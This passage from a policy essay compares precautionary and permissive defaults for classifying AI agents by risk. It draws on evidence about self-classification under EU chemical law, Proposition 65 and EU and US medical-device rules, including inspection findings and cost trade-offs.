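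*The Hidden Success of a Conspicuous Law* (2020) argues that Proposition 65 also forces companies to communicate along their supply chains. A similar effect would be useful for AI agents, because the vendor and the business customer each have facts the other lacks.

A harsh default isn't enough by itself, as the US Endangered Species Act shows. The act bars landowners from harming listed animals, which can include altering the animals' habitat. In 1982 Congress created an exception for landowners who got a permit by submitting a satisfactory conservation plan, but for years hardly anyone did. Plans were expensive and approval was uncertain, and because enforcement was patchy, a landowner could often build quietly and hope nobody noticed.

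This changed in the 1990s, when the government used the threat of listing a songbird, the California gnatcatcher, to get developers in southern California to bargain. By September 2001 landowners and officials had negotiated more than 360 plans covering 30 million acres. Some landowners thought the process looked like extortion, and Karkkainen concedes that the two are hard to tell apart.

### The case against precaution

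A precautionary default can be hard on people who have done nothing wrong. In one Proposition 65 case, plaintiffs sued dentists for failing to warn patients about the mercury in their fillings. The plaintiffs produced no evidence that the exposure was harmful, but the court held that the dentists had to prove it posed no significant risk. Critics call the law draconian, and attempts to pass similar laws in Ohio, New York, Massachusetts, Illinois and Texas failed.

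Such a rule is hardest for small developers, because a test costs about the same whether a product has ten customers or 10,000. Karkkainen notes that the risk assessments needed under Proposition 65 are often beyond the technical abilities of an ordinary polluting plant. California exempts businesses with fewer than ten employees. Copying that exemption for AI agents would be risky, since a company with nine employees could sell a hiring agent to a supermarket chain that receives thousands of applications.

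Precaution can also waste inspectors' time. Suppose an inspector can study 100 high-tier agents a year, chosen at random. In the first row of the worked example, a regulator that distrusts only blanks puts 270 agents in the high tier, and the inspector will find about 33 risky ones. If the regulator also distrusts every declaration, the high tier contains all 1,000 agents, and the inspector will find about 10.

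Lost benefits are a stronger objection if the high tier keeps useful products off the market. If O is 10 instead of 1 and U is still 20, the threshold rises to 33%. That is exactly the share of risky agents among the blanks in the first row, so the two defaults are equally good. If O were any higher, the permissive default would be better. Estimating O requires a record of what happened under a default, and medical devices and the software tools that agents call both offer some evidence.

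A precautionary default also gives developers more reason to lie. Under a permissive default, the developer of a risky agent can stay in the low tier by leaving the attribute blank, but if blanks count as high-risk, the developer has to enter something false. Developers could also restructure or relabel the product. In *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, Paz (2025) argues that companies may break up, modularise or rebrand high-risk AI systems to avoid regulatory thresholds without making them much safer. He considers this a rational response to rules whose burden grows with the assessed risk, and he doubts that finer risk categories would solve the problem. His argument is theoretical, but the hiring agent split into three harmless-looking modules would be an example.

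This objection is weaker than it looks, because a developer who switches from silence to a lie gets the same low tier that a permissive default would have given anyway. In the worked example, a precautionary default for blanks does worse than the permissive one only if developers declare more than 91% of risky agents safe. A lie also leaves a record, so a regulator can punish it. US environmental law relies heavily on self-reporting, and several statutes have specific penalties for falsifying records, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Enforcement of Federal Pollution Control Laws*. Still, a false answer can do damage that a blank doesn't, because a customer might rely on it.

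### A cheap way down

The main drawback of precaution is that safe agents get stuck in the high tier. A rebuttable presumption lets developers show that these agents belong in a lower tier. Its value depends on how much the review costs and how often it clears a risky agent by mistake.

In the first row of the worked example, precaution about blanks costs 380, of which 200 comes from the ten risky agents that developers declared safe and 180 from the safe agents with blank boxes. Suppose all 270 developers who left the box blank ask for a review. Each review costs 0.1, a tenth of the cost of over-classifying an agent, and always clears a safe one. If the reviews also catch every risky agent, the total falls to 227. If they wrongly clear 5% of the risky agents reviewed, the total is 317. If they wrongly clear more than 8.5%, the total is higher than it would be without reviews.

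At this price, the regulator would do even better to ask all 1,000 developers for evidence and ignore declarations made without it. The reviews would cost 100, and wrongly clearing five of the 100 risky agents would cost another 100. The total would be 200 however many developers were willing to lie. If each review cost 0.5, the total would be 600, which is worse than trusting declarations when developers declare 10% of risky agents safe, but much better when they declare half of them safe.

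The review therefore has to be careful without taking much work, which is possible only if the evidence is easy to check. Proposition 65's published exposure levels make checking easy for chemicals, because a business can compare its own emissions with a known number. For agents, a regulator could publish a list of features that count as proof. Suppose a scheme gives weight to human oversight, and the vendor of the hiring agent removes the box that selects all 300 names. A regulator with a trial account could confirm the change in minutes. Recruiters could no longer reject 300 people with one click, although the change wouldn't prove that they read each application.

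The US National Environmental Policy Act requires a long environmental study before any federal project that would significantly affect the environment. Agencies often avoid the study in a similar way, by adding measures that bring the expected damage below "significant". Karkkainen thinks this arguably serves the law's purpose, since the agency identifies the main harms and limits them. Critics answer that the agency chooses its remedies without the study that would have shown whether they were the right ones. The vendor of the hiring agent could make the same mistake by fixing the approval screen without testing whether the rankings are fair.

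A regulator can also save developers work by asking only for attributes that could change the tier. In Narayanan and Nagaraj's formula for financial agents, an agent with an impact score of 2 can never score more than 14, whatever its autonomy and tools, so it is always in the loosest tier. Its developer could leave the autonomy box blank, and a precautionary default wouldn't change the tier. If the impact score is 10, the value assumed for autonomy can decide the tier. The regulator could therefore demand proof of autonomy only for agents with high impact scores, provided that it doesn't let the firm's own managers set those scores unchecked.

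## How often are self-classified chemicals classified too low?

Chemical companies in the European Union classify most of their own products, much as the maker of the hiring agent would, and authorities have checked thousands of these classifications. In a large inspection campaign in 2018, 17% of the mixtures that inspectors could assess were classified wrongly. In an earlier comparison of substances that already had a binding classification for cancer and similar hazards, 3% to 4% of companies' declarations were too mild, after correction for form-filling mistakes.

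The inspectors' figure includes classifications that were too high as well as too low, and the companies in the earlier comparison could have looked up the right answer. Neither figure is therefore the share of all chemicals that companies under-classify.

### How a company classifies a chemical

The rules are in the CLP Regulation, a law from 2008 on the classification, labelling and packaging of chemicals. It covers substances, such as acetone, and mixtures, such as paint. A manufacturer or importer of a hazardous substance goes through four steps:

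1. It gathers the available data on the substance.
2. It compares the data with the criteria for each hazard class, such as flammable liquids or carcinogens.
3. It labels and packages the product accordingly, with warning symbols and hazard statements.
4. It notifies the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) of the classification within a month of placing the substance on the market. ECHA publishes the classification in an online inventory.

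For a mixture, the supplier can often calculate the classification from the ingredients. Suppose a cleaning product contains 3% of a substance that is extremely toxic to fish. Such substances have a multiplier. If it is 10, the ingredient counts as 30%, which is above the 25% threshold for the warning "very toxic to aquatic life". A supplier who forgets the multiplier counts the ingredient as 3% and leaves the warning off.

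The CLP Regulation sets hazard classes that trigger duties under other laws, though it doesn't ban anything itself. *Fulfilling the criteria for CLP classification*, by Kättström, Beronius and colleagues, identifies 20 such EU laws. Nineteen impose duties when a substance causes cancer, causes genetic mutations or harms reproduction, and seven prohibit some use of such substances or exposure to them. A company that classifies its product as a carcinogen must print a frightening label, and because of these laws it may also lose customers such as toy makers.

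For the most serious hazards, the EU can set a harmonised classification, which binds every supplier of the substance. A national authority usually makes the proposal, a committee of experts at ECHA gives an opinion, and the European Commission decides. The committee can deliver only about 60 opinions a year. Most chemicals have only the supplier's own classification. In 2014, companies had notified about 125,000 substances, while the list of harmonised classifications had fewer than 4,200 entries.

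### When missing data means no warning

For most health hazards, the CLP Regulation lets suppliers leave a warning off when there is no evidence of danger. It has criteria for classifying a substance as a carcinogen, for example, but Kättström and colleagues point out that it doesn't require anyone to test for cancer. If a substance hasn't been tested and nothing else suggests a danger, the supplier leaves the cancer warning off, and the label looks the same as that of a substance that passed every test.

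The notification to ECHA contains more information than the label. According to *The Classification and Labelling Inventory*, a guide from Ireland's Health and Safety Authority, a company that classifies a substance for some hazards but not others has to give a reason for each omission. The reason can be that it had no data, inconclusive data, or data showing that the classification doesn't apply. A form for AI agents could require the same explanation, so that a regulator could distinguish a company that never measured how often recruiters change the ranking from one that measured it and found that they often do.

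However, the inventory is a poor place to look for the most complete kind of under-classification, where a company treats a hazardous substance as harmless. A company has to notify ECHA of a substance only if it classifies the substance as hazardous, or if the substance needs registration under a separate law called REACH. If it wrongly considers a substance harmless and sells too little of it to need registration, it doesn't have to tell ECHA anything.

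REACH partly makes up for the missing data. It requires companies that make or import larger quantities of a substance to register it and submit information about its hazards. According to Pharos' *DK-EPA*, an entry in a database of chemical hazards, a substance made or imported in small quantities needs the basic set of data only if computer models or other knowledge suggest that it may be hazardous. Denmark's environment agency publishes predictions from such models and estimates that they are correct about 80% of the time. A prediction can therefore trigger the data requirement even when the company has reported no hazard, but some of the wrong predictions will classify dangerous substances as safe.

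The extra data seem to matter. FoBiG's *Impact of REACH on classification for human health hazards* describes a comparison of 142 substances produced in very high volumes. For a substantial number of them, the REACH registrations contained stricter classifications than the harmonised ones, often for additional hazards. The harmonised classification therefore isn't necessarily the true one, since it can be out of date or cover only some of the hazards. But REACH registration covers only part of the market. When the European Commission was preparing to revise the CLP Regulation in 2022, companies had registered 22,930 substances and notified 212,425, about nine times as many.

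### Companies that disagree about the same substance

Many companies can sell the same substance, and each may notify its own classification. In 2021, about 44,500 of the 205,900 notified substances (21.6%) had at least two self-classifications.

Disagreement between companies is weak evidence of under-classification, so it does not follow that companies under-classify a fifth of all substances. Suppose nine importers classify a solvent as a skin irritant and a tenth does not. The tenth may have missed a study, or it may have a newer study showing that the other nine are too cautious. Both classifications can also be right, because one importer's solvent may contain an irritating impurity that another's does not. Agreement is also weak evidence that a classification is correct, because a substance with a single notifier always has a single classification, and ten companies that rely on the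 same outdated study will make the same mistake.

The Commission's 2022 review nevertheless treated the disagreements as a serious problem. It found a particularly high number of incorrect, obsolete and conflicting entries in the inventory and attributed them to the procedure, which required companies only to try to agree. Companies could not see who else had notified the same substance, and they had hardly any incentive to revisit an entry after submitting it.

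According to ECHA, the situation had improved by 2021, but it is hard to tell by how much. A 2017 study found that 59% of companies had several notified classifications for a single substance, but this isn't directly comparable with the 2021 figure, which is based on substances rather than companies.

### Milder than the binding classification

Where a harmonised classification exists, a company's declaration can be compared with a fixed answer. ECHA's *2014 CMR Report* (2015) did this for substances with a harmonised classification as carcinogens, mutagens (which damage genes) or reproductive toxicants. It counted the notifications in the inventory in May 2014 that were milder than the binding classification:

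| Hazard | Notifications | Milder than the binding classification | After correction for form errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cancer** | 122,750 | 7,178 (5.8%) | 4,224 (3.4%) |
| **Mutations** | 54,130 | 4,737 (8.8%) | 1,640 (3.0%) |
| **Harm to reproduction** | 90,543 | 8,961 (9.9%) | 3,316 (3.7%) |

The correction makes a large difference because many companies knew the right classification but entered it in the wrong part of the form. Nickel diacetate, for example, can cause cancer and harm reproduction. Of its 1,136 notifications, 1,005 did not have the correct classification, but all 1,005 had the correct warnings in the section on labels. An automatic count would have treated these 88% as under-classified, although the companies had apparently just misunderstood the form.

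The remaining 3% to 4% really are classified too low, which is the clearest evidence of under-classification in the inventory. But these classifications were easy to get right, because the law had already set them and companies only had to find the entry and copy it. An AI developer judging whether a system is high-risk usually has no such list.

The newest entries are better evidence of how companies classify chemicals when they decide for themselves. Thirteen of the classifications in the study had become binding only in December 2013, less than six months before ECHA took its data, and companies' notifications deviated significantly from 11 of them. Many of these notifications probably date from before the classifications became binding, when each company relied on its own judgement. Some companies may also have corrected their labels without updating the inventory.

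Eleven out of 13 is not a general error rate, however, because authorities propose harmonised classifications for substances that worry them and have less reason to act on a substance that everyone already classifies strictly. The figure also counts substances with significant deviations, so most companies selling one of those substances may still have classified it correctly.

Companies also had trouble with entries that cover a group of substances, such as "arsenic acid and its salts". To apply such an entry, a company has to realise that its product belongs to the group. Notifications deviated significantly for seven of the 23 group entries. Providers of AI systems face a similar task when a law lists a broad use, such as recruitment, and they have to decide whether their product falls within it.

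The errors were spread very unevenly. Of the 601 entries that ECHA could compare directly, 332 had no milder notifications, and only 69 had more than 5% after correction. Deviations were also much rarer in REACH registrations than in the inventory as a whole. The data that REACH requires may explain this, but registering companies may also have more expertise.

### What inspectors found in 3,391 mixtures

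The largest set of inspections covers mixtures, which are what most people buy. In 2018, inspectors from 28 European countries examined 3,391 mixtures at 1,620 companies in a campaign called REF-6. According to ECHA's *REF-6 Project Report* (2019), they assessed the classification of 3,109 mixtures and judged 539 (17%) incorrect. They had not reached a conclusion on another 131 when they reported.

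ECHA does not say how many of the 539 errors were too low and how many were too high, so the share of these mixtures classified too low could be anywhere between zero and 17%. The label errors are weak evidence that some classifications were too low. Inspectors found 310 labels with errors in the warning symbols, and 47% of these were missing a symbol, which understates the hazard. But a company can classify a mixture correctly and still forget to print the symbol.

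Suppliers use safety data sheets to inform business customers about a chemical's hazards and ingredients, and gaps in these sheets also point towards under-classification. Inspectors found that 482 of the sheets they checked lacked the multipliers for toxicity to fish and other aquatic life, while 619 included them. An omission is harmless if the multiplier is 1. If it is 10 or 100, a customer who uses the substance in a new mixture and leaves out the multiplier will underestimate the hazard.

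How the inspectors chose mixtures matters even more. Only mixtures that a company had already classified as hazardous were eligible, so the 17% excludes the worst form of under-classification, in which a hazardous mixture, such as a corrosive drain cleaner, is sold as harmless. Each country also decided which companies and products to inspect. If inspectors chose those where they expected errors, the error rate for hazardous mixtures in general would be lower than 17%. ECHA warns that the results do not necessarily represent the European market.

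In a smaller part of the same campaign, inspectors checked whether 151 substances followed their harmonised classification and found that 14, or 9%, did not. ECHA had flagged some of the cases in advance by screening its database for suspicious entries, and about half of the flagged cases that inspectors followed up were in breach. A regulator that quoted only the flagged cases would make the problem look more than five times as common as it was among all 151 substances.

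REF-6 inspectors also found at least one fault in 44% of the mixtures. Many of these faults were unrelated to the hazard class, such as missing contact details or a label in the wrong language. Checks on online shops have found even higher failure rates, including 75% of 2,752 products in one project, but those inspectors were checking whether adverts displayed the required hazard information. A product can fail that check even if it is classified correctly.

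In REF-6, inspectors found faulty mixtures at 45% of small and medium-sized companies and 44% of larger ones. This is some evidence against assuming that a large developer's declarations need less checking, although the inspectors may have chosen harder cases at the larger companies.

Most of the companies were not punished. Of the 945 measures inspectors took, 375 were written advice, 222 were administrative orders, only 90 were fines, and 14 were criminal complaints or referrals to prosecutors. This could mean that most of the faults were honest errors, but authorities may also prefer advice because it is quicker and doesn't require them to prove intent. The figures cover every kind of fault, so they don't show how many of the 539 misclassifications were deliberate.

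### What the inspectors took on trust

For 90% of the mixtures in REF-6, inspectors checked the classification using the ingredients listed in the safety data sheet, which the supplier writes. For 28%, they used other information from the company, such as the exact recipe, either as well or instead. The campaign therefore tested mainly whether companies had applied the rules correctly to the ingredients they had declared. If a company had left out a hazardous ingredient, its classification could have passed.

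This would be like accepting that the hiring agent "assists" recruiters and then checking that the vendor had followed the rules for assistants. That check can catch a misunderstanding of the rules, but not a false or mistaken declaration.

The list of ingredients is not always reliable, as a small project in 2015 and 2016 showed. ECHA's software had flagged eight REACH registrations in which the company had not applied a harmonised classification that the declared composition required. ECHA's *Forum pilot project on CMRs and Skin Sensitisers* (2016) reports that national inspectors confirmed a breach in four. The explanations included an accidental error, a faulty chemical analysis and a company that had updated its paperwork before it had finished removing an impurity from its product.

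In five of the eight cases, the company defended its classification by saying that the information it had sent to ECHA was wrong. Usually it said the substance contained less of a dangerous impurity than the registration stated, or none. Some companies had laboratory results to support this. By the end, three companies had adopted the stricter classification, and three had changed the declared composition so that the stricter classification no longer applied. One had stopped making the substance, and one case was still open.

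Some cases that looked like under-classification were therefore overstated attributes. The project covered only eight cases, all picked because they looked suspicious, so it can't show how common either problem is. It does show that a regulator who challenges a low tier should expect some developers to revise the facts they declared instead of the tier, and should ask for proof when they do.

Laundry capsules must withstand a certain pressure so that a child cannot easily burst them. When inspectors in REF-6 asked for evidence of this, only three of the 67 products they checked lacked sufficient justification. German authorities then sent ten products to a laboratory, and three burst too easily. ECHA notes that the results conflicted with the manufacturers' own laboratory certificates, and suggests that the lack of a standard test may be one reason.

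A paper check found problems in about 4% of products, while a physical test of ten products found them in 30%. Ten products are too few for a reliable failure rate, and the test measured capsule strength rather than hazard class. For an AI agent, the equivalent of the physical test would be running the agent or reading its usage logs.

### Making companies explain a lower classification

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/2865* (2024) has since amended the CLP Regulation, and its changes to the inventory began to apply on 1 July 2026. A company must now give a reason if it notifies a milder classification than the most severe one in the inventory for the same substance and hazard. It must also update its notification within six months of deciding to change a classification.

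Suppose two importers classify a dye as a suspected carcinogen and a third wants to leave the warning off. Previously the third importer could simply submit its own entry. Now it has to explain why it disagrees, for example by pointing to a purer version of the dye. The most cautious competitor's classification becomes the starting point. This resembles a rebuttable presumption, but a weak one, because the importer can use the milder classification without anyone's approval.

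Companies' names are now also public, unless a company can justify withholding its name for commercial reasons. Importers who disagree can therefore contact one another, and a customer can see which supplier has the mildest label. If ECHA considers an entry incomplete, incorrect or obsolete, it must ask the company for a correct one.

*Regulation (EU) 2025/2439* (2025) left the date for the inventory rules unchanged. It postponed several other parts of the reform to January 2028, including new rules on label design, online offers and relabelling deadlines, because companies had complained about the cost and the Commission wanted to simplify those rules.

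The reform has two weaknesses. A company that introduces a stricter classification than anyone else also has to give a reason, so the first supplier to take a new danger seriously has extra paperwork. The duty to explain also arises only after a company has chosen a stricter classification. If no company has tested the dye for cancer, they all leave that entry blank and none of them has to explain why.

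A regulator could try the same approach with AI agents. If nine vendors of CV-ranking agents declared their products high-risk and a tenth did not, the tenth would have to explain how its agent differed. Comparing agents would be harder than comparing chemicals, because two agents are rarely as alike as two samples of the same chemical, but the approach would cost little and would show inspectors where to look first.

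### Rules that assume the worst

Some related laws treat missing information about chemicals in the opposite way. In *Verlezza* (C-487/17), the EU Court of Justice ruled in 2019 on waste that could be hazardous or non-hazardous depending on its composition. The court held that a company with waste of unknown composition must look for the hazardous substances that could reasonably be there. If the company still cannot tell whether the waste is hazardous after as thorough an assessment as the circumstances allow, it must classify the waste as hazardous.

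The default applies only when uncertainty remains after a serious search, so a bare suspicion does not trigger it. The court did not require companies to test for every substance that exists. A similar rule for AI agents would first require the vendor to examine its usage logs, and would put the agent in the high tier by default only if it was still unclear whether the agent belonged there.

Germany's rules on protecting water from industrial installations treat a substance as highly hazardous to water, the strictest of three hazard classes, until someone classifies it. A company that stores a fairly harmless liquid therefore has a reason to get it classified.

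The 2024 amendments to the CLP Regulation added a precautionary rule for conflicting evidence about substances with several constituents. If one constituent is known to cause cancer, tests suggesting that the whole substance is safe cannot override that evidence. This prevents a company from choosing the more convenient data, but it can lead to over-classification if the constituent is less dangerous in combination than alone.

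The European Union exempted plant extracts from some of the new rules because research on certain extracts had indicated that a constituent's hazards might not appear in the extract as a whole. The Commission has until December 2029 to review the science and report on whether the law should change.

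## What happened when makers of medical devices chose their own risk class?

In the EU, a company that makes a low-risk medical device can put it on sale without anyone else checking it. These rules resemble AI law more closely than chemical rules do, because a device's class depends mainly on what the maker says it is for. No regulator has published the share of self-certified devices that are in too low a class, although inspectors in two countries have found examples.

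Medical devices offer better evidence about default rules. For laboratory tests, the EU replaced a permissive default with a precautionary one, and the share of tests that need an outside check rose from 7% to 84%. The United States goes further and puts any new kind of device in the highest class until its maker shows that it belongs in a lower one.

### The class that nobody else checks

The EU's Medical Device Regulation replaced an older directive in May 2021. It sorts devices into four risk classes: I (the lowest), IIa, IIb and III. According to *Medical Device Apps*, an introduction for developers, the maker of a class I device compiles the technical documentation and declares that the device meets the rules. The maker of a device in a higher class has to apply to a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has approved to assess devices. Makers pay these bodies, which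 are usually private companies.

Staying in class I saves a lot of time and money. OpenRegulatory's *The MDR Class I Software Situation* estimates that an audit by a notified body delays a software product by at least a year and costs a mid-five-figure sum. OpenRegulatory, a consultancy that sells help with these rules, bases the estimate on its own experience with clients.

The maker's stated intended purpose determines the class, as it does under the AI Act. It also determines whether the product is a medical device at all. *When Is Software a Medical Device?* (Ludvigsen, Nagaraja and Daly, 2021) calls the maker's intention a "gatekeeper" to the whole regulation. *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software in Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2019, revised June 2025), from the MDCG, a committee of national regulators, states that the risk of harm to patients is not a criterion for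 whether software counts as a medical device.

Small differences in purpose can therefore decide whether an app is a medical device. An app that measures heart rate is a device if its purpose is to monitor a disease, but not if its purpose is sport. An app that prevents sunburn is not a device, because sunburn is an injury and the legal definition includes preventing disease but not preventing injury. MDCG warns that an ambiguous statement of purpose can lead to misclassification.

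Ludvigsen and colleagues want regulators to interpret intention more broadly and use objective criteria, so that a company can't avoid the rules by describing its product carefully. They found no public information on how national authorities had used their powers under the old directive.

### How Rule 11 moved software up

The old directive put most stand-alone software in class I. *Can Standards and Regulations Keep Up With Health Technology?* quotes an acknowledgement in official guidance that the directive's classification rules "were not written with software in mind".

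The new regulation has a rule for software, Rule 11. It works in three steps:

1. Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa. It moves to IIb if a wrong decision could seriously harm someone's health, and to III if it could cause death or irreversible harm.
2. Software that monitors processes in the body, such as breathing, is in class IIa, or IIb if a change could mean immediate danger.
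3. All other medical software is in class I.

The first step covers nearly all medical software, because most of it is meant to inform a medical decision. Class I is a permissive default, but it applies only to software that no other class covers.

The Dutch National Institute for Public Health and the Environment (RIVM) estimated the effect before the regulation applied. Van Drongelen, de Bruijn and colleagues (2019), in *Apps under the medical devices legislation*, collected 271 health apps from app stores and Dutch health websites and judged that 56 were medical devices. They then classified those 56 under both sets of rules:

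| Class | Old directive | New regulation |
|---|---|---|
| **I** | 33 (59%) | 9 (16%) |
| **IIa** | 16 (29%) | 35 (63%) |
| **IIb** | 6 (11%) | 10 (18%) |
| **III** | 1 (2%) | 2 (4%) |

Under the new rules, the share of devices that needed a notified body rose from 41% to 84%. One app, which its maker could certify alone under the old rules, moved from the lowest risk class to the highest. It predicts whether a patient with chronic liver disease will die within three months, and doctors use the score to decide who gets a donor liver first.

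The table does not show that app makers broke the rules. RIVM chose the classes itself from short app store descriptions and did not compare them with the classes the makers had declared. The old directive allowed the maker of the liver app to use class I, so the rule was at fault.

The study also looked for the CE mark, which a maker must put on a device to show that it meets EU rules. RIVM found no mark on 36 of the 56 devices, but some of the 36 may well have had one. It could not open 13 of the apps whose status was in doubt, because they cost money, required a login or were no longer available. Others may not have been meant for Europe.

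RIVM wrote to 16 makers about missing or unexpected CE marks, and only three answered. One was already getting a mark. Another showed that RIVM had wrongly judged its heart rate monitor to be a medical device. The third had consulted a lawyer and then put a mark on an app that RIVM considered exempt, apparently out of caution.

### What inspectors found in class I

Norway's medical products agency (DMP) sent a questionnaire to 82 software makers and collected information on about 220 products, some of which used AI. It then reviewed documents and carried out inspections. Its public summary for 2022 to 2025, *Offentlig sammendrag av resultater*, reports that many makers either did not know that their software was a medical device or were deliberately trying to get around the rules. The agency also found makers that had put their software in too low a risk class in order to avoid certification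 by a notified body.

This is unusually direct evidence of a motive, but DMP gives no numbers. It also combines honest errors with deliberate evasion.

Sweden's Medical Products Agency contacted 65 makers of class I software and 41 makers of other class I devices in 2025. *Erfarenheter från Läkemedelsverkets tillsyn* (Sjöåker, 2026), a presentation by one of the agency's investigators, lists wrong classification among the common faults but gives no count. Some makers did not answer the agency. Others had no agreement with a notified body, which a maker needs to keep selling an old class I product that belongs in a higher class under the new rules. Some of them may not have realised that their product had moved to a higher class.

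A separate Swedish inspection in 2026 shows how an authority can overturn a declared class. Tandem Health had put its AI scribe in class I. The scribe listens to a medical consultation, drafts the notes and writes them into the patient's record. The inspectors read the company's marketing and technical files, watched a demonstration and tested the scribe with simulated consultations. According to Tandem Health's *MDR Class I is not enough for an AI medical scribe* (2026), they concluded that the scribe belonged in class IIa or higher, because clinicians use the notes for later decisions about the patient's care.

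Tandem's own risk file helped to undermine its classification, because it listed delayed diagnosis due to misinterpreted information as a possible harm. That could only happen if the notes influenced medical decisions. The inspectors rated the fault as minor because the company was already preparing to move up a class, and a notified body certified the scribe in class IIa in May 2026. This account comes from the company's summary of a preliminary report. Tandem Health acknowledges a commercial interest, and as a certified company it would gain if its competitors also had to get certified.

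A regulator could use the same method for the hiring agent. If the vendor declares that its software only "organises applications", but its internal risk register lists the risk that qualified candidates never reach a recruiter, at least one of the documents is wrong. Comparing them is cheaper than testing the agent, but it works only if the vendor wrote an honest risk register before anyone asked for it.

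### Experts disagree about the right class

The share of devices "classified too low" is meaningful only if experts agree on the correct class, and for apps they often don't. In *The regulatory status of health apps that employ gamification*, a panel of regulatory experts classified 69 health apps with game elements. The panel considered 27 to be medical devices, 10 to be potential devices and 32 not to be devices.

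The experts' agreement on the risk class had a kappa of 0.33, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For eight apps, their votes split between "not a medical device" and class IIa. A maker would have no duties under the medical device rules in the first case and would need an outside audit in the second. Three other apps received votes ranging from class IIa to class III.

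Some class I classifications that one inspector considers wrong would therefore look correct to another. This makes honest disagreement more likely and deliberate under-classification harder to prove.

Makers have mostly had to copy one another for guidance on what belongs in class I. Elunurm (2023), in *mHealth application as a class I medical device*, studied apps that makers had registered in class I under the new regulation and identified what they had in common. Most helped patients cope with a condition, often through digital exercises or cognitive behavioural therapy sessions. But this method relies on the makers' own classifications, so if many were too low, the resulting criteria would be too lenient.

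Competitors can also end up under different rules. OpenRegulatory lists 23 software products in class I, including one for patients with depression, and reports hearing that a regulator considered such software at least class IIa. This evidence is anecdotal, but an honest company that pays for an audit could plausibly lose customers to a rival that skips it. Inspections may be too rare to prevent this. The Swedish National Audit Office's *Supervision of medical devices is ineffective* (2025) found that the state's supervision was too limited for the size of the market, partly because the Medical Products Agency had prioritized other work.

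### What the higher classes cost

Moving products to a higher risk class helps only if assessors have time to review them. In spring 2023, the EU had 39 notified bodies designated under the new rules, and all of them answered a survey for the Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Study supporting the monitoring of availability of medical devices* (2025). By October 2022, notified bodies had received 8,120 applications under the Medical Device Regulation and issued 1,990 certificates, according to the European Commission.

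The EU responded by extending the deadlines. Software that was in class I under the old directive and moved to a higher class under Rule 11 can stay on sale until the end of 2028 if its maker meets certain conditions. The EU adopted the regulation in 2017, so the stricter classes will not apply to every older product until 11 years later.

These extensions apply only to existing products. As Elunurm points out, a company with a new app has to comply with the regulation immediately. An older app with the same function can meanwhile stay on the market without an outside check, even if the new one is safer.

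According to OpenRegulatory, many startups avoid the expense by staying out of the EU market, while others remove features until their software fits class I. Removing a feature can be good if it was dangerous, but patients lose out if it was useful and safe. The number of products Rule 11 has kept off the market is hard to estimate because nobody records the apps that companies decide not to launch.

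In December 2025 the Commission proposed changes to the device rules that would make class I the formal starting point for software. A German software maker argued in *Urgent technical adjustment to MDR Annex VIII, Rule 11* (2026) that the exceptions were so broad that class I would remain out of reach in practice. Sweden's Medical Products Agency, Läkemedelsverket, warned that the proposal as a whole would make it harder for notified bodies to stay profitable and keep their expertise, and that they might leave the market as a result. The European Parliament and the member states must agree to the proposal before it can become law.

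### Laboratory tests and the short list

The EU regulates laboratory tests, such as those for HIV or cholesterol, under separate rules. The old directive put riskier tests on two lists. List A included tests for HIV, hepatitis and the main blood groups, and list B included tests for chlamydia and rubella. A notified body had to assess the tests on both lists and played a limited role for tests that people use at home. Makers could certify all other tests themselves.

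This default depended on lawmakers knowing in advance which tests would be risky. When companies developed a test for Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain disease, it was on neither list, so it did not need an outside assessment. The EU had to amend its rules to cover the test.

The new regulation, which has applied since May 2022, reverses the default. It has four risk classes, from A (the lowest) to D. Makers can certify class A products themselves, but this class covers only instruments, specimen containers and general laboratory products. Any test that no other rule covers goes into class B and needs a certificate from a notified body.

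Van Drongelen, de Bruijn and colleagues (2018), in *The impact of the new European IVD-classification rules on the notified body*, drew a random sample of 1,000 entries from the Dutch register. They removed 54 that had too little information or were not laboratory tests, and classified the other 946:

| | Old directive | New regulation |
|---|---|---|
| **Maker certifies the test** | 881 (93%) | 150 (16%) |
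| **Notified body needed** | 65 (7%) | 796 (84%) |

Of the 881 tests that makers could certify themselves, 731 (83%) moved to a class that needs an outside check. Five went to the highest class, including two that screen donated blood or organs for viruses. More than half of the 881 moved only to class B, which requires a much lighter assessment than class C.

Makers had mostly followed the old rules, which were far more permissive than the new ones, so it would be wrong to conclude that they had under-classified 83% of these tests. We also can't tell from the study how many of the 731 tests were dangerous enough to justify the extra work. As with software, there were too few assessors, and the EU has extended the deadlines for older tests to between the end of 2027 and the end of 2029, depending on their class.

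### 122 coronavirus tests

During the pandemic, coronavirus tests were a new product on neither list. The default for unlisted products was permissive, so makers could certify the versions for professional use themselves.

*Comparative sensitivity evaluation for 122 CE-marked rapid diagnostic tests for SARS-CoV-2 antigen* (Scheiblauer, Filomena and colleagues, 2021) compared 122 tests on sale in Germany, using the same panel of 50 specimens with different amounts of virus. A test passed if it detected at least 75% of the specimens that contained a lot of virus. Ninety-six tests passed and 26 (21%) failed, a few of them completely.

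This was a modest standard, since a test could miss a quarter of the most infectious specimens and still pass. But the evaluation measured how well the tests performed and didn't check their risk class, so all 122 could have been classified correctly under the old directive. It also didn't compare them with tests that a notified body had assessed, so it can't show how many of the 26 an outside check would have stopped.

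### The American default

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts medical devices into three risk classes. Most makers of medium-risk devices show that their product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. If no equivalent exists, the law automatically puts the device in class III, the highest, even if it poses little risk.

A maker can ask for a lower class through a procedure called De Novo, so class III works as a rebuttable presumption. The maker submits evidence about the device's risks and benefits and explains which controls would make it reasonably safe. If the FDA agrees, the device moves to class I or II. If not, it stays in class III and normally needs the most demanding form of approval.

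Congress created the De Novo route in 1997. At first a maker had to apply under the ordinary procedure and fail before it could use De Novo, but since 2012 makers have been able to apply directly. The FDA grants a few dozen De Novo requests a year, compared with roughly 3,000 clearances for devices that have a predecessor. It aims to decide within 150 days, excluding time the company spends answering questions, but the whole process often takes about a year. The standard fee in the 2025 financial year was $162,235, compared with $540,783 for a class III application.

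A successful request also helps later companies, because it creates a new device type and lets competitors use the first device as a predecessor. The first company pays most of the cost of proving that this kind of product belongs in a lower class. A regulator of AI agents could similarly let a new agent use an earlier one as its predecessor, if the two were alike enough to compare.

### Leaving the system through "wellness"

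A strict default applies only to products that count as medical devices. US law excludes software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to diagnosing or treating disease. The FDA also does not enforce the device rules for low-risk "general wellness" products. A company can therefore avoid class III by describing its product differently.

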